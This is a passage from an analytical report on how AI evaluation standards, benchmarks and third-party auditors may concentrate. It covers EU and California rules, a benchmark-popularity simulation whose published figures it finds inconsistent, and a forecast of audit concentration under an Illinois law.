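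Legal status could also cost the standards bodies money. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to give two non-profits free access to four standards, mostly on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. If free access became normal, the bodies' national members would lose some sales.

California leaves more room for rivals because its agency must consider work by standards bodies, government agencies, auditors and AI companies before setting criteria for IVOs. The Forum's AEF-1 could therefore influence the rules without first going through ISO.

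### Why people settle on a few yardsticks

Too many standards can be as unhelpful as too few. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and argues that companies do not know which to follow or whom to hire to check them. Anyone writing another standard can either introduce new rules, which might be better but will add to the confusion, or copy the existing rules, which keeps things simple but makes those rules harder to replace.

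Shared tests also let customers compare developers. If ten developers each pick one of five tests at random, only about 9 of the 45 pairs will have used the same test. If all ten use one test, a customer can compare any pair. Each new user therefore makes a popular test more useful to everyone else, even if a better test exists.

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, built a simple simulation of how this happens with benchmarks. At each step, an evaluator arrives and either publishes a new benchmark or uses an existing one. The chance of choosing an existing benchmark, i, is:

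chance of choosing i = Aᵢ^1.5 · exp(−βOᵢ) / the sum of the same expression for every benchmark

A is a benchmark's popularity, which rises by one with each use. The power of 1.5 gives popular benchmarks more than their proportional share. O is overuse, which also rises by one with each use but falls slowly while evaluators are using other benchmarks. β is how strongly evaluators tire of overused tests, which developers may have learned to game.

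Suppose one benchmark has a popularity of 100 and another has 25. Without fatigue, the first has an 89 per cent chance of being chosen (1,000 / 1,125), more than its 80 per cent share of total popularity. With overuse scores of 60 for the first and 10 for the second, and a β of 0.05, the first benchmark's chance drops to about 40 per cent.

Cebrian and colleagues ran the simulation for 10,000 steps, varying the level of fatigue and the rate at which new benchmarks appeared. They measured concentration with the index used above for donors, the sum of the squared shares, which is 1 when a single benchmark gets all the use. When almost no new benchmarks appeared, one dominated however strong the fatigue was. Once the chance of a new benchmark reached about 1 in 10,000 per step, the index fell below 0.2. They concluded that the arrival of new benchmarks matters far more than fatigue with old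 ones.

The published settings do not fit this result well. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a run of 10,000 steps would produce only one new benchmark on average, but the index cannot fall below 0.2 unless there are at least six benchmarks. Either the others existed from the start or the settings differed from those published. If the simulation began with a single benchmark, fatigue could have had little effect at the lowest rates, because evaluators usually had no alternative. New tests plausibly reduce concentration, but the exact threshold is not reliable.

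The simulation also leaves out most of what this section has discussed. All its benchmarks are equally good and cost nothing to make, no law favours one of them, and none ever disappears. New ones arrive at a fixed rate, whereas organisational ecologists expect founders to respond to crowding. The simulation counts benchmarks instead of the organisations that make them. If Google published ten popular new tests, the index for benchmarks would fall while Google became more influential.

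Cebrian and colleagues' data on real benchmarks do not clearly support the simulation either. They found no statistically reliable fall in concentration, even though the number of benchmarks rose sharply after 2021. They also report that the leading institution had about 31 per cent of all influence over benchmarks, measured mainly by citations. That share alone would put the concentration index for institutions at 0.096 or more, but they report 0.042, so the share, the index or both must be wrong.

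### Many specialists or a few large firms

Many evaluators can work to the same standard. For example, many competing auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. Brundage and colleagues hope for something similar in AI, with several levels of certification for auditors and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw their accreditation. Small specialists could then win work before they are well known.

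Financial auditing is a less encouraging precedent. American law has guaranteed demand by requiring audits of public companies since the 1930s, but eight large firms became four between 1989 and 2002, through three mergers and the collapse of Arthur Andersen. *Audits of Public Companies* (US Government Accountability Office, 2008) found that the four audited 98 per cent of public companies with revenue above $1 billion, but only 22 per cent of the smallest, down from 44 per cent in 2002.

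Both forecasts could be right about different clients, as resource partitioning would predict. The Illinois law requires audits only of developers with revenue above $500 million, which resemble the clients served mostly by the four big firms. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to extend to companies that use AI, such as employers that screen job applicants. That would create thousands of smaller clients and much more room for small evaluators.

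Specialist firms could fare better in AI than in accounting. A large company needs financial auditors in dozens of countries, while an AI developer may do most of its safety work in one or two offices. Rules on conflicts of interest could also exclude big firms that sell other services. For instance, Accenture might struggle to qualify as Anthropic's auditor in Illinois because it also helps sell Claude.

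Small evaluators could also form consortia to share audits, though Kalkar and colleagues would require one member to take responsibility for the whole audit. But developers may prefer a lead auditor that can pay for its mistakes, which favours accounting and consulting firms. SecureBio might then get plenty of work as a subcontractor, but it would depend on the lead firm for clients.

A few lead auditors, with specialists working under them, will most likely audit the leading developers. If so, **three or fewer organisations will lead at least three quarters of the audits that developers publish under the Illinois law for 2028 and 2029**. This forecast is an inference from financial auditing. If eight developers each picked one of thirteen evaluators at random and kept it for both years, the chance of this much concentration would be about 24 per cent.
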